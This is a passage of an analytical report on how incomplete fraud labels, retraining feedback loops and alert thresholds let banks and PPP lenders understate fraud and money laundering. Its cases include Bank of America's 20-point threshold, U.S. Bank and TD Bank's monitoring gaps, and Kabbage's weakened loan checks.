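Accounts used to move stolen money are also difficult to identify because the victim is often a customer of another bank. The bank that receives the money sees a deposit followed by a quick withdrawal, and its own customer has no reason to complain. It may learn about the fraud only when the victim's bank or the police contact it. If its staff then record the account under money laundering, a separate fraud department may never receive the label.

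### How retraining repeats old decisions

Banks retrain their models regularly, and the gaps in the labels carry over from one model to the next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model's decisions determine which cases and outcomes enter its next training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such effects, calls a loop self-fulfilling when the decisions lead to data that confirm the model's predictions.

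Suppose criminals start using transfers to newly opened accounts. The bank handles 1,000 such transfers a month, of which 100 are fraudulent. Its model was not trained on this pattern and gives each transfer a score of 0.02. The threshold is 0.05, so they all go through.

1. Victims report 40 of the 100 frauds before the next training. The other 60 enter the data as legitimate payments.
2. The new model learns from 40 known frauds in 1,000 transfers and raises the score to 0.04, which is still below the threshold.
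3. The bank approves the next month's 1,000 transfers too, and victims again report 40 frauds.

After six months the data contain 6,000 transfers with 240 known frauds. The estimated fraud rate is still 4%, while the true rate is 10%. The estimate's margin of error has shrunk from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.5, so the wrong figure now looks much more reliable. With complete labels, the model would have scored these transfers at 0.10 after the first month and flagged them.

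Retraining on blocked cases causes the opposite error if the bank labels them all as fraud. Suppose it sets its threshold so that it blocks 5% of honest applicants for new accounts. The next model learns to block people who resemble them. The bank uses the same labels to set the new threshold, so these blocks count as correct, and it can block another 5% of the applicants who still carry an honest label. If each model repeats all the earlier mistakes, the share of honest applicants blocked by the nth model is

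1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 5% for the first model, then 9.8%, 14.3% and 18.5%. The bank's own measurements show 5% each time.

### Two simulation studies

Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, observed a similar rise when they simulated this process with real applications. Several of them worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. They used more than 500,000 online account applications to a large retail bank, collected over eight months, of which about 1% were fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of data, used the fourth month to choose its settings and threshold, and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated this three more times, moving forward one month each time. From the second round on, if an earlier model had flagged an application, they labelled it as fraud in the data for training and for setting the threshold, which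 the paper describes as common practice.

In each round they aimed for a false-positive rate of 5%, meaning the share of honest applicants that the model flags (not the false-positive ratio). Judged by the dataset's original labels, the real rate roughly tripled between the first round and the last. Among older applicants it rose from 8% to 30%. Someone with only the altered labels would have believed that the overall rate was still 5%. Discarding old training data, which many firms do to save storage, narrowed the gap between the believed and real rates but made the treatment of age groups more unequal.

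Pombal and colleagues don't measure missed fraud. They assume that fraud in an approved application is always discovered, so the only hidden errors in their experiment are cases where the model flagged an honest applicant.

Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender and its applicants. In each of 12 periods, 100 new people applied, along with people the lender had previously refused. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, estimated each applicant's chance of repaying, and the lender approved everyone above 50%. One group made up 15% of the population, and the researchers removed from the initial training data every member of that group who would have repaid. The model therefore refused the whole group. The lender learned whether applicants would repay only if it approved them, so retraining did not correct the mistake.

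The researchers calculated an observed AUC from the data the lender collected and a true AUC from an unbiased sample of the whole population, which a real lender would not have. The table gives the results for one setting, in which they ran each simulation ten times.

| Simulated lender | Observed AUC | True AUC | Share of the affected group approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased initial data | 0.795 | 0.671 | 0% |
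| Biased initial data, with 1% of refused applicants approved at random | 0.783 | 0.738 | 14.6% |
| Unbiased initial data | 0.779 | 0.777 | 58.6% |

The observed AUC ranks the three lenders in exactly the wrong order. A manager who relied on it would keep the worst model and conclude that the random approvals had slightly reduced performance, although they raised the true AUC from 0.671 to 0.738. Some of the observed differences are small, but the same reversal appears in seven of the paper's eight settings.

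The simulation is about repayment rather than fraud, and the researchers built the exclusion into the initial data. It therefore shows that an indicator can rank worse models above better ones, but it cannot show how often this happens in banks.

### What a bank can infer while it waits

In recent research, Deng proves that a bank with old or incomplete fraud labels can guarantee nothing about its current fraud risk without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. The proof compares two hypothetical situations in which the bank has seen the same payments, scores and past outcomes. In one, none of the payments the system is now approving are fraudulent, and in the other, all of them are. No calculation based on what the bank has seen can tell the two situations apart.

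Deng proposes that the bank set a limit in advance on how fast the risk can rise, and automate a decision only if recent random checks support it. The system can automate fewer decisions when labels take longer to arrive. In a test on public data about cryptocurrency money laundering, with simulated checks on 20% of transactions, it could automate 75.3% of decisions when labels were immediate and 42.4% when they arrived seven periods late. The guarantee holds only if the risk rises no faster than the limit, and the bank cannot verify this from the labels it already has.

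The bank can also monitor the payments themselves for changes, which it can see at once. Solozobov tested such a monitor on a public dataset of about 590,000 online transactions, with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitor detected every change that affected how the payments looked. It failed when the payments looked the same as before but different ones were fraudulent. This is a serious weakness in fraud control, because criminals try to make their payments look like everyone else's.

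Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. Until its label arrives, a payment with a score of 0.20 counts as one-fifth of a fraud and four-fifths of a legitimate payment. The method recovered the detection rate in some of their tests on real data, but it corrected precision only partly. Its error depends on how well calibrated the scores are, and a model trained on data that counts unreported fraud as legitimate is badly calibrated. In the example of the transfers to new accounts, the method would count 1,000 unlabelled transfers with a score of 0.04 as 40 frauds, when there are 100.

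From 8 June to 2 August 2026, Ant's three models scored payments from small and medium-sized merchants without blocking any, so that every fraud had a chance to surface. Han and colleagues found that the top 0.5% of the new model's scores contained 29.8% of the fraud that people later reported, compared with 7.4% for the model it was meant to replace. The test still depended on victims to report the fraud, and Ant had to let through payments that it might otherwise have stopped.

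### Gaps that nobody intended

All of these gaps can arise without anyone intending to mislead. A programmer who needs to fill an empty field may set old alerts to "no fraud found", and an analyst may publish monthly figures after 30 days because the board meets then. A model can stop detecting a type of fraud because its victims don't report it. By the definition used here, the result is still metric gaming if the indicator improves and the fraud control doesn't.

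Gaps in the fraud data also make deliberate gaming hard to detect. A manager who wants a lower reported fraud rate can leave alerts unread or report each month before most complaints arrive, and the data will look much like a careless bank's. Label delay is a plausible explanation for the low rate, and often the true one. To estimate how much fraud is missing, the bank has to collect labels it would not normally get, for example by releasing a random sample of blocked payments. Determining whether anyone intended the gap requires other evidence, such as emails or minutes that record why the bank changed a rule.

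## What happened when automated rules limited the alerts that investigators saw?

On 13 October 2026, three agencies of the US Treasury penalised Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, over its suspicious-activity monitoring and its compliance with sanctions. The bank's software sent a customer's alerts to an investigator only when they added up to a set number of points. The bank's own tests showed that much of the activity just below that number should have been reported to the government, but the bank did not lower the number until December 2023.

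The monitoring covered both fraud and money laundering, but most of the published findings are about money laundering. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in a law firm's note to clients titled *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, write that it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all. They describe systems that followed fixed rules, which the bank's investigators had programmed. The software had no training signal to exploit, so any gaming was done by the people who chose the settings.

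### The penalties and the admissions

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) receives suspicious activity reports and enforces the Bank Secrecy Act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions. FinCEN credits the OCC's penalty against its own, as Mundo Now's *Bank of America Fine Tops $1.21 Billion Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) sets out:

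| Agency | Penalty announced | Payable after the credit |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | $1,200,000,000 | $450,000,000 |
| OCC | $750,000,000 | $750,000,000 |
| OFAC | $11,662,930 | $11,662,930 |
| Total | | $1,211,662,930 |

The first two announced penalties add up to $1.95 billion, but that sum counts $750 million twice. Crowley and Priamursky include the OFAC settlement in the $1.2 billion, but the U.S. Treasury announced a total of more than $1.21 billion, which is correct only if the settlement is added to the $1.2 billion.

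In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admits the order's statement of facts and that it willfully committed the violations, which lasted from at least 1 January 2018 to 1 July 2025. To establish willfulness in these civil cases, the government needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness. It does not have to prove that anyone knew the conduct was illegal or had a bad motive. The bank admitted willfulness only in this civil sense.

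The bank admitted less in other proceedings. The OCC (2024) issued a cease-and-desist order against it in December 2024, partly for filing suspicious activity reports late, and listed "transaction monitoring and models" among the unsafe or unsound practices. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) reports that the bank neither admitted nor denied the charges and paid no penalty at the time. The OFAC settlement concerns 475 "apparent" sanctions violations. *Lawsuit claims Bank of America buried $5B in suspicious transactions* (Romero, 2026) reports that investors filed a class action in November 2026 over unproven allegations that the bank misled them about its compliance.

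BusinessToday's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty* reports that the bank accepted responsibility for getting compliance right. The bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime and completed much of the work its regulators required.

### How alerts became a case

The Legal 500 gives the fullest account of Event Processor, the monitoring system the bank built itself. Event Processor scored each alert, grouped alerts by customer, and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank originally chose this threshold by "stakeholder judgment", meaning the opinion of people involved, rather than by measuring how much suspicious activity fell below it. Internal tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors earned only one point each.

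Investigators may never see slow, steady activity. A customer who sets off a one-point alert every month collects 13 points in 13 months. Older alerts then drop out as new ones arrive, so the total never reaches 20, even if the activity goes on for ten years. With one-point alerts, a customer would have to set off more than three every two months to get an investigator's attention.

The weights matter as much as the threshold. If a bank halves every weight, a group needs twice as many alerts to open a case, as if the threshold had gone from 20 to 40. A board that asks only whether the threshold has changed would not learn of this. Some weights were zero, so no number of the alerts they applied to could open a case. Crowley and Priamursky report that the bank gave certain exempt customers no points for risk factors related to cash machines or to structuring, the practice of splitting cash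 into deposits small enough to avoid a report.

A threshold like this can also make the bank's record of filing on time look better than it is. The 30-day deadline starts only once the bank has judged activity suspicious, so it never starts for a group at 19 points, which gets no review. If the bank measures punctuality from the date of its own judgment, it can file every report on time while reportable activity below the threshold goes unreviewed for years. The OCC did not accept that way of measuring punctuality. It found that poor monitoring had led to large numbers of late reports, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a summary of the agency's announcement.

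### What the bank's own tests found

In a below-threshold test, the bank had employees review groups that scored just below the threshold of 20 as if they were cases. Between 38% and 45% of those groups led to a suspicious activity report, according to The Legal 500's account of FinCEN's order. At those rates, investigators would have read between 1.2 and 1.6 harmless groups for each reportable one, whereas the fraud system in the base case flags 6.1 legitimate payments for each fraud. The comparison is loose, because a report requires only suspicion, but it shows that investigation was still productive just below the threshold.

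A bank has less freedom to weigh costs when setting this threshold than it has with payment fraud, because it has a legal duty to report transactions that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, in the words FinCEN quotes from the regulations. Nobody expects monitoring to find everything, however, and The Legal 500's article advises banks to set an objective tolerance for false negatives, which Bank of America lacked for most of the period. For example, a bank could decide in advance to lower the threshold if more than 5% of the groups just below it prove reportable. The published yields were about eight times that hypothetical limit.

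The bank's validation reports repeatedly documented the badly set weights and the high yields below the threshold. Even so, the 2021 recalibration for "case load reduction" lowered the weights overall, and the bank described the loss of some reports as "permissible". Some individual weights may have gone up, which could have improved monitoring of particular risks. But a high yield below the threshold is a reason to raise the weights overall.

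According to FinCEN's findings, a second episode occurred in 2023, when the bank's global head of financial crimes at the time directed a senior manager to repeat a test that had revealed gaps in the controls. The repeat test's conclusion was that Event Processor was "working as intended".

It is reasonable to repeat a test if someone has found a mistake in it, but repeating it because the result is unwelcome makes false reassurance more likely, even when everyone runs it honestly. Suppose a test wrongly clears a faulty system one time in five. If managers repeat every unfavourable test once and keep the later result, they will clear a faulty system 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). Allowing a third attempt raises this to 49%. Someone who sees only the final report cannot tell how many times the test was run.

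### After the threshold came down

After lowering the threshold in December 2023, the bank carried out a one-time look-back and found nearly 8,900 reports that it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion of activity. That is about $450,000 per report, or 90 times the $5,000 reporting minimum, so the system had been missing more than trivial sums. FinCEN also found that the bank had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. The two amounts probably overlap, so adding them would risk double counting. Both amounts cover suspicious activity, and IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* cautions that such activity does not by itself establish that a customer committed a crime.

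The bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, according to ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. The Legal 500 reports that this would have doubled the number of investigations, which implies that the bank had been doing roughly 16,000 a month. By these estimates, each new employee would have handled about 21 investigations a month, or one every working day.

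These figures also limit what anyone can conclude from the test yields. If 38% of 16,000 extra investigations led to a report, the bank would file about 6,100 more reports a month and would pass the look-back's total in about six weeks. Either the yield drops steeply at scores further below the old threshold, or the look-back covered only part of what the bank had missed, or both. The 38% to 45% range applies to a narrow band of scores, so multiplying it by all the groups that Event Processor never escalated would produce a large and unsupported estimate.

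In 2024, the bank had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator, according to the OCC's penalty order, which Crowley and Priamursky cite. A bank that lowers its threshold faster than it hires investigators can expect a backlog, though the lower threshold may not have caused all of this one. The change would have looked like a deterioration to anyone watching the indicators, because alerts waiting in a queue count towards the backlog, while those in a group at 19 points don't count towards any indicator. A manager who judged the department by its backlog would have had a reason to restore the old threshold.

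### What does the OCC's 18% to 44% measure?

Crowley and Priamursky also report, from the OCC's order, that between 2019 and 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that its system captured. This wording suggests a miss rate, the share of all reportable activity that investigators never saw, but the range could instead be a yield, the share of unescalated groups that proved suspicious on review. Its upper end is close to that of FinCEN's 38% to 45%, which is a yield. The similarity is a reason for caution but does not settle which measure the range represents.

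The yield below a threshold and the miss rate can differ widely. Suppose investigators find 4,000 reportable groups above the threshold, and a review of the groups below it shows a yield of 30%. If there are 2,000 groups below the threshold, 600 are reportable, and the miss rate is 600 ÷ 4,600, or 13%. If there are 40,000, then 12,000 are reportable, and the miss rate is 75%. Without confirmation of which measure the OCC used, 18% to 44% can't be taken as the share of suspicious activity that Bank of America missed.

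The OCC's broader findings do not depend on that percentage. The agency concluded that the system had not properly monitored trillions of dollars in transactions and that the bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching investigators. More than a year after the 2024 order, the bank was still failing to escalate such activity.

### A clearance that the system used again

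Event Processor used a points total to keep alerts from investigators. Crowley and Priamursky describe another rule that removed alerts based on an analyst's earlier decision. If an alert stopped a payment and an analyst cleared the alert as a false positive, the system automatically released later payments whose alerts matched the same criteria.

They do not attribute the rule to a particular agency's order. The rule released payments, so it may have been part of sanctions screening, in which software holds a payment if a name resembles one on a government list. Event Processor looked for patterns in a customer's activity over many months. The Legal 500 reports that OFAC traced the apparent sanctions violations to problems including poorly calibrated alerts and late watchlist updates.

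Such a rule is useful when a customer named Carlos Gómez shares his name with someone on the list, because an analyst gains nothing by checking his birth date every month when he pays his rent. But the stored criteria may also fit a different Carlos Gómez, or the analyst's original decision may have been wrong.

Suppose a sanctioned company attempts 50 payments that all match the same criteria, and analysts wrongly clear one alert in ten. If analysts review every alert and their errors are independent, about 5 of the payments go through. If the system reuses the first wrong clearance, the chance that the nth payment goes through is

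1 − 0.9ⁿ

Over 50 payments, this adds up to about 41. The analysts are no less accurate than before, but they can no longer notice the mistake. Meanwhile, their queue is shorter and payments clear faster, so the workload and customer service indicators both improve.

### What a lower threshold could not fix

Besides activity that scored just below 20 points, the bank missed activity involving deposits of negotiable instruments, such as cheques and money orders. Event Processor gave these deposits only limited coverage, and high-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars this way with practically no monitoring. The bank also did not distinguish money orders from other negotiable instruments.

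The Legal 500 describes two customers, both online car auctions, that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. FinCEN sorted these into about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million, an average of about $3,000 a group. Many groups consisted of money orders in round amounts with consecutive serial numbers and totalled just under $3,000, the level at which buyers have to identify themselves. The pattern fitted a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illegal proceeds and export them.

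Investigators did see some of this activity. By 2022, one of the auctions had been the subject of more than 100 money-laundering cases, and compliance staff recommended closing its accounts because the bank could not understand where the auction's money came from. The employees who managed the relationship objected that it was "a large and valued client". In March 2023, the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk and kept the customer, a decision that a different alert threshold would not have changed.

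The bank's lower thresholds also did not stop customers who claimed to work in logistics or electronics from paying off strangers' credit cards and wiring money to China "for goods", a pattern that FinCEN associates with Chinese money-laundering networks. Many of these transactions took place after the change.

The total number of investigations was a poor measure of how well Event Processor worked, because it included cases that other people had found. For several years, subpoenas, police inquiries and other outside events prompted more than a third of the investigations. According to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*, FinCEN complained that the bank had in effect left much of its detection work to law enforcement and other financial institutions.

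### Merrill Lynch and the same 20 points

Event Processor also monitored customers of Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage business. In June 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Merrill $7.5 million, censured it and ordered it to stop the violations. Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*.

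The SEC's findings cover the period from 8 April 2020 to 10 September 2024, when Merrill delegated most of its Bank Secrecy Act work to its parent. Only groups with at least 20 points went to investigators. According to *Merrill Lynch’s $7.5 Million SAR Penalty*, an article by the software vendor Alessa, internal analyses had indicated that many groups below 20 would probably have led to reports if investigated. *SEC fines BofA's Merrill Lynch $7.5M over AML lapses* (Place, 2026) puts the unreported activity at hundreds of millions of dollars.

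The case supports the account of the threshold in FinCEN's order, since another regulator examined the same system and objected to the same number, but it is not evidence about a separate system. A brokerage has different customers and risks from a retail bank, yet one setting at the parent determined which customers' alerts investigators saw at both.

### Why did the threshold stay at 20?

The regulators concluded that the bank had acted for financial reasons. FinCEN found that managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. The Treasury said the bank had put revenue ahead of compliance resources.

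The size of the saving is plausible. If the 750 extra employees had each cost $100,000 a year, an invented but modest figure, the bank would have spent an extra $75 million a year, or $450 million over the six years from January 2018 to December 2023. The bank therefore had a financial reason to leave the threshold alone, but this doesn't show that the people who made the decisions acted for that reason.

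Some of the OCC's findings suggest incompetence. It found that the officer in charge of Bank Secrecy Act compliance and the staff lacked sufficient skills and expertise, and that the bank's auditors had missed long-standing problems that examiners later found. Such a bank might leave a bad threshold in place simply because nobody took responsibility for it.

Neglect is a weaker explanation for the events of 2021 and 2023, because in one case someone chose to describe a change in risk weights as a reduction in caseload, and in the other a senior executive ordered a test repeated. Neither fact proves that anyone meant to hide suspicious activity, since a manager can sincerely believe that investigators have too many weak cases and that a test was flawed.

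The 2021 recalibration counts as metric gaming under this report's definition, even without proof of intent, if the bank treated the smaller caseload as a success. The caseload was supposed to reflect how much activity needed investigation. The bank reduced it by changing the weights, while its own tests indicated that too much activity was already going uninvestigated.

### U.S. Bank and TD Bank

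Between 2009 and 2014, U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts that its monitoring software produced, and it based the caps on how many employees were available to read them. In February 2018, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its parent company, U.S. Bancorp, under the Bank Secrecy Act. They deferred the prosecution under an agreement in which the company accepted responsibility for the conduct described in a statement of facts.

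If suspicious activity doubles, a system that opens a case at a fixed threshold of 20 points will probably open more cases, and managers will see the workload rise. A system with a cap, which passes on only the 500 highest-scoring alerts each month (an invented number), will still pass on 500. The score an alert needs to reach investigators rises with activity, although nobody changes a setting. Because the cap keeps the workload constant, managers cannot tell from it how much crime there is.

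U.S. Bank also tested alerts that fell below its thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 25% of the below-threshold alerts they had reviewed over the previous year had led to suspicious activity reports. According to prosecutors and FinCEN, the bank kept the caps and later stopped the testing. A subsequent look-back review produced 2,121 reports on about $720 million of transactions. At Bank of America, a higher share of the reviewed alerts led to reports, but the banks used different software and sampled different alerts, so the percentages do not show which bank was the worse offender. The evidence about the purpose of the caps is stronger for U.S. Bank, because it based them on the size of its staff.

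TD Bank's failure in the United States began before any transactions were scored. The Justice Department found that from January 2018 to April 2024 the bank's automated monitoring left out all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts, most cheques and several other kinds of transaction, which together made up 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to offences that included conspiring to launder money. BusinessToday puts the total settlement at about $3 billion, and IBTimes Australia reports that FinCEN's part of the penalty was $1.3 billion.

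Reviewing alerts just below a threshold could not have revealed that gap, because the software never scored those transactions. A yield or false-positive ratio based on TD's alerts would have described only the other 8%. The prosecutors also described an internal policy, the "flat cost paradigm", under which managers were expected to keep budgets level from year to year as the bank grew. The policy is evidence of pressure on spending, but it doesn't establish that anyone left a type of payment out of monitoring to improve an indicator.

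### Alerts that close automatically

A monitoring system can also cover every payment but close its alerts before anyone reads them. The case of Community Federal Savings Bank, a much smaller institution in New York, raises this possibility. On 21 May 2026, the OCC (2026) announced a consent order against the bank for violations that included failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and suspicious activity reporting.

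Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the OCC criticised the controls of a bank whose size and payment processing, including cross-border payments, had grown significantly since 2020. The order reportedly also describes a triage system that automatically closed a very high percentage of incoming alerts. That would be a more direct limit on investigators than Bank of America's points, because the software had already identified each item as potentially suspicious.

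The closure rate alone does not prove that the system was bad. If software closes 9,500 of 10,000 alerts, the rate is 95% whether 10 of the closed alerts deserved a report or 950 did.

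## What happened when lenders automated approvals for speed and volume?

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, private lenders in the United States began making government-guaranteed emergency loans to small businesses under the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP). The program ran until May 2021 and paid out about $800 billion. Lenders earned a fee on every loan and bore little of the loss if the borrower committed fraud. Their income therefore depended on how many loans they approved and how quickly, and some online lenders automated their checks to increase both.

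The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded in *How Fintechs Facilitated Fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program* (2022) that at least tens of billions of dollars had probably gone to ineligible or fraudulent applicants, often with the involvement of financial technology companies (fintechs). The subcommittee investigated for 18 months and reviewed about 83,000 pages of internal documents from more than a dozen fintechs (Michigan Public, 2022).

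### A fee for every loan

*The United States' Complaint in Intervention* (2024), which the Justice Department filed in a lawsuit over one lender, sets out the program's rules. A business could typically borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, counting no more than $100,000 a year for each employee, so the maximum was $20,833 per employee. The Small Business Administration (SBA) forgave the loan if the borrower spent it on wages and certain other costs, and repaid the lender if the borrower defaulted. In 2020 lenders also received a 5% fee on loans below $350,000, or about $1,042 on a loan of $20,833. CFO Dive puts the total fees for all lenders at $36.2 billion.

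The SBA guaranteed the loans without first reviewing the applications. It relied on the lenders, who had to obtain evidence of a payroll, review the figures in good faith and run the identity checks that anti-money-laundering rules require. A lender could trust the borrower's documents and was not responsible if the borrower lied, but it could lose the guarantee if it neglected its own duties.

A missed fraud normally costs a lender money, but here it earned the same fee as an honest loan. Suppose a lender is certain that an application is fraudulent. If it approves the loan, it keeps the fee F unless the SBA later refuses to pay, in which case it loses both the fee and the loan L. Leaving aside processing costs, approval is profitable as long as the chance of refusal q satisfies

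q < F ÷ (F + L)

With a 5% fee, the limit is about 4.8%, so a lender that expected the SBA to refuse fewer than one fraudulent loan in twenty-one had no financial reason to turn away even obvious fraud. Refusals and lawsuits also take years. In March 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn estimated in *DOJ Continues False Claims Act Enforcement of PPP Loans Into 2026* that the government had roughly five more years to sue.

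Speed mattered because Congress had set aside a limited sum, and a lender still checking an application when the money ran out earned nothing from that application. Lenders also received the fee only after paying the borrower, which gave them a reason to hurry any review before payment.

### What Kabbage checked

Kabbage, an online lender in Atlanta, is the best-documented example, but many of the allegations against it are still unproven. The bankrupt company accepted a government claim of up to $120 million against its remaining assets, according to the Justice Department's 2024 announcement, *Kabbage Inc. Agrees to Resolve Allegations*. It admitted that it had miscalculated loans, for example by counting pay above $100,000, but made no such admission about its fraud controls. In December 2024 the government joined a lawsuit against three former executives. The Justice Department's *United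 States Joins Lawsuit Against Former Executives of Kabbage Inc* notes that the government's claims were allegations and that there had been no determination of liability. The details below come from the complaint in that lawsuit unless another source is named.

Kabbage had never made a profit up to 2019, and in early April 2020 it expected to run out of cash by the autumn. The chief executive set a goal of more than $5 billion in PPP lending and told senior staff that the company needed to submit over $1 billion a day. By August, Kabbage had handled more than $7 billion in loans for itself and two partner banks, and received over $217 million in fees.

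The company kept some of its checks but weakened or postponed them:

| Check | What Kabbage did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
| Link to the applicant's bank account, showing its owner and history | Removed it from the approval process in April 2020 |
| Identity score from an outside vendor | Kept it, but lowered the passing score in June 2020 |
| Review by a person when software raised a concern | Kept it, but mostly after sending the application to the SBA |
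| Proof that the business was operating in February 2020 | Told reviewers to confirm only that the applicant had uploaded a file |
| Software that looks for altered documents | Had used it on about 2% of applications by June 2020 |
| Automatic refusal of applicants with low identity scores | Did not adopt it after an employee warned that it would stop 45% to 50% of applications |

People made these choices, not an AI system that found its own shortcut. The complaint is about thresholds, vendors' scores and software that read numbers from tax forms. Kabbage's head of strategy wanted to keep processing costs below $50 a loan. The fee on a single-employee loan of $20,833 was about twenty times that, so the company could have afforded much more checking. But checking took time, and the company lost the fee when it found a fraud.

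In August 2020, Kabbage announced that it had processed more than 75% of its approved applications without human review, and its chief executive credited automation. Lowering the passing score raises this percentage even if the software gets no better at recognising real businesses.

Kabbage had six or seven fraud analysts during the program. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the company had halved its risk and account review staff while approving billions of dollars in loans. When an analyst asked about several applications from the same device, a risk manager replied that "the risk here is not ours".

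The complaint also describes pressure on the company's fraud data. In February 2020, the head of strategy allegedly told the head of fraud not to classify accounts as fraudulent because doing so would harm investors. In April, she found data showing that about 25% of incoming PPP applications were fraudulent. He did not believe the figure and removed her from the post within days. The company's president later dismissed her. The company does not appear to have tested her estimate, which was an early one from new controls and could have been wrong, before replacing her with someone who had no experience in fraud prevention.

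By mid-August, analysts had reviewed about 70,000 suspicious cases but could not tell whether they were fraud. The analysts had orders not to reject an application without definitive proof, and Kabbage did not collect enough documents to prove fraud. A fraud rate based on confirmed cases would have excluded all of these cases.

Loan forgiveness also removed the default that would normally alert a lender to an invented business, and could make the loan look like a success. In October 2020, Kabbage's executives discussed whether the SBA might automatically forgive all loans under $50,000. The head of strategy said Kabbage might then have the most forgiven loans in the program, which would be "not a bad talking point".

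### Forged tax forms

In July and August 2020, Kabbage approved loans to twelve companies at one address in Park Forest, Illinois, all supposedly with the same owner. Eleven of them borrowed exactly $53,229 each for the same ten employees, and the other borrowed $53,125. All twelve submitted identical wage figures. The program required a business to have been operating on 15 February, but state certificates showed that the companies were formed that summer, and one had existed for a day when Kabbage paid it. Kabbage earned $31,932.20 in fees on the twelve loans.

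Each of these applications might have looked plausible on its own, but together they were clearly suspicious. An employee had warned in May about groups of applicants whose tax forms showed the same amounts. At the end of July, about a week before the 2020 lending ended, Kabbage told staff that it had introduced a way to find such groups.

The document software could not have solved this problem alone. A customer service employee pointed out that it checked for altered documents, not invented payroll numbers. A blank tax form filled in with false figures contains no alteration to find. To catch false figures, a lender has to compare them with something the applicant doesn't control, such as tax records or a bank account. Kabbage had removed the bank link from its approval process, and one of its fraud analysts wrote that reviewers had no real way to confirm that applicants had filed their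 forms with the tax authority.

Some forgeries were much cruder. Two applicants at one address in Plano, Texas, each submitted a blurry photograph of a tax return with computer text placed over it, and each received $20,833. AI tools can now make more convincing images, which weakens any check that relies on a document's appearance, but lenders can still compare claimed income with the deposits in an applicant's bank account. One of the Plano applicants claimed an annual income above $100,000 and supplied a bank statement showing $200 in deposits.

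### Comparing ten million loans

Kabbage alone cannot show whether online lenders in general approved more fraud. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared lenders across the whole program. An August 2021 draft by Griffin and colleagues describes a sample of 10,697,219 loans from 4,902 lenders, worth $782 billion in total. Online lenders had made 3.1 million of the loans and traditional lenders 7.6 million. The researchers looked for four main signs of false information:

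- a company that does not appear in state business registers, or whose dates there do not fit the program's rules
- several loans to businesses at one residential address
- pay per employee that is abnormally high for the industry and area
- a large difference between the jobs claimed for the PPP loan and those claimed in another federal aid program

None of these signs proves fraud. For example, a family may run two real businesses from one house. The draft identified 1.8 million questionable loans worth $76 billion, but later figures were lower. The McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that 12% of loans, worth $64 billion, had at least one sign, compared with 23% of loans from online lenders. If online lenders made the same share of loans as in the draft, the rate for traditional lenders was about 7.5%.

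Griffin and colleagues tested whether the signs were harmless errors. Errors should be spread fairly evenly, while people who invent a payroll tend to choose the figures that pay best or come to mind first. The signs were more common among loans that claimed pay of exactly $100,000 per employee, the highest amount that counted, and among loans based on round monthly amounts. Both patterns were stronger at online lenders. At those lenders, 35.6% of loans were in excess of the number of businesses that the census listed for the loan's industry and county, compared with 13.1% at traditional lenders.

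They then searched criminal records for a random sample of 150,000 individual borrowers from 2020. Borrowers from online lenders were more than 3.5 times as likely to have a felony record. Borrowers whose loans showed the other signs were also more likely to have one, by varying amounts. Harmless clerical errors would not explain why these signs were linked to felony records, although a felony record does not make an application false.

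Suspicious lending grew after the initial rush, which contradicts another possible explanation, that lenders made early mistakes and then improved. According to American Banker's *Fintechs found to be much likelier to OK suspicious PPP loans*, the draft put the share of online loans with warning signs at about 10% in the early stages and above 40% by the end. Lenders with high rates of suspicious loans in 2020 made more loans in 2021, with even higher rates, and often lent again to borrowers whose first loans had looked suspicious.

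These tests make it hard to dismiss the signs as noise, but the two groups of borrowers still differed. Only 22.8% of online loans went to corporations or limited liability companies, compared with 65.8% of traditional loans. Traditional lenders also had far more repeat borrowers in 2021. Griffin (2022) disclosed to Congress that he runs a consulting firm that investigates financial fraud, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

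### The case for the lenders

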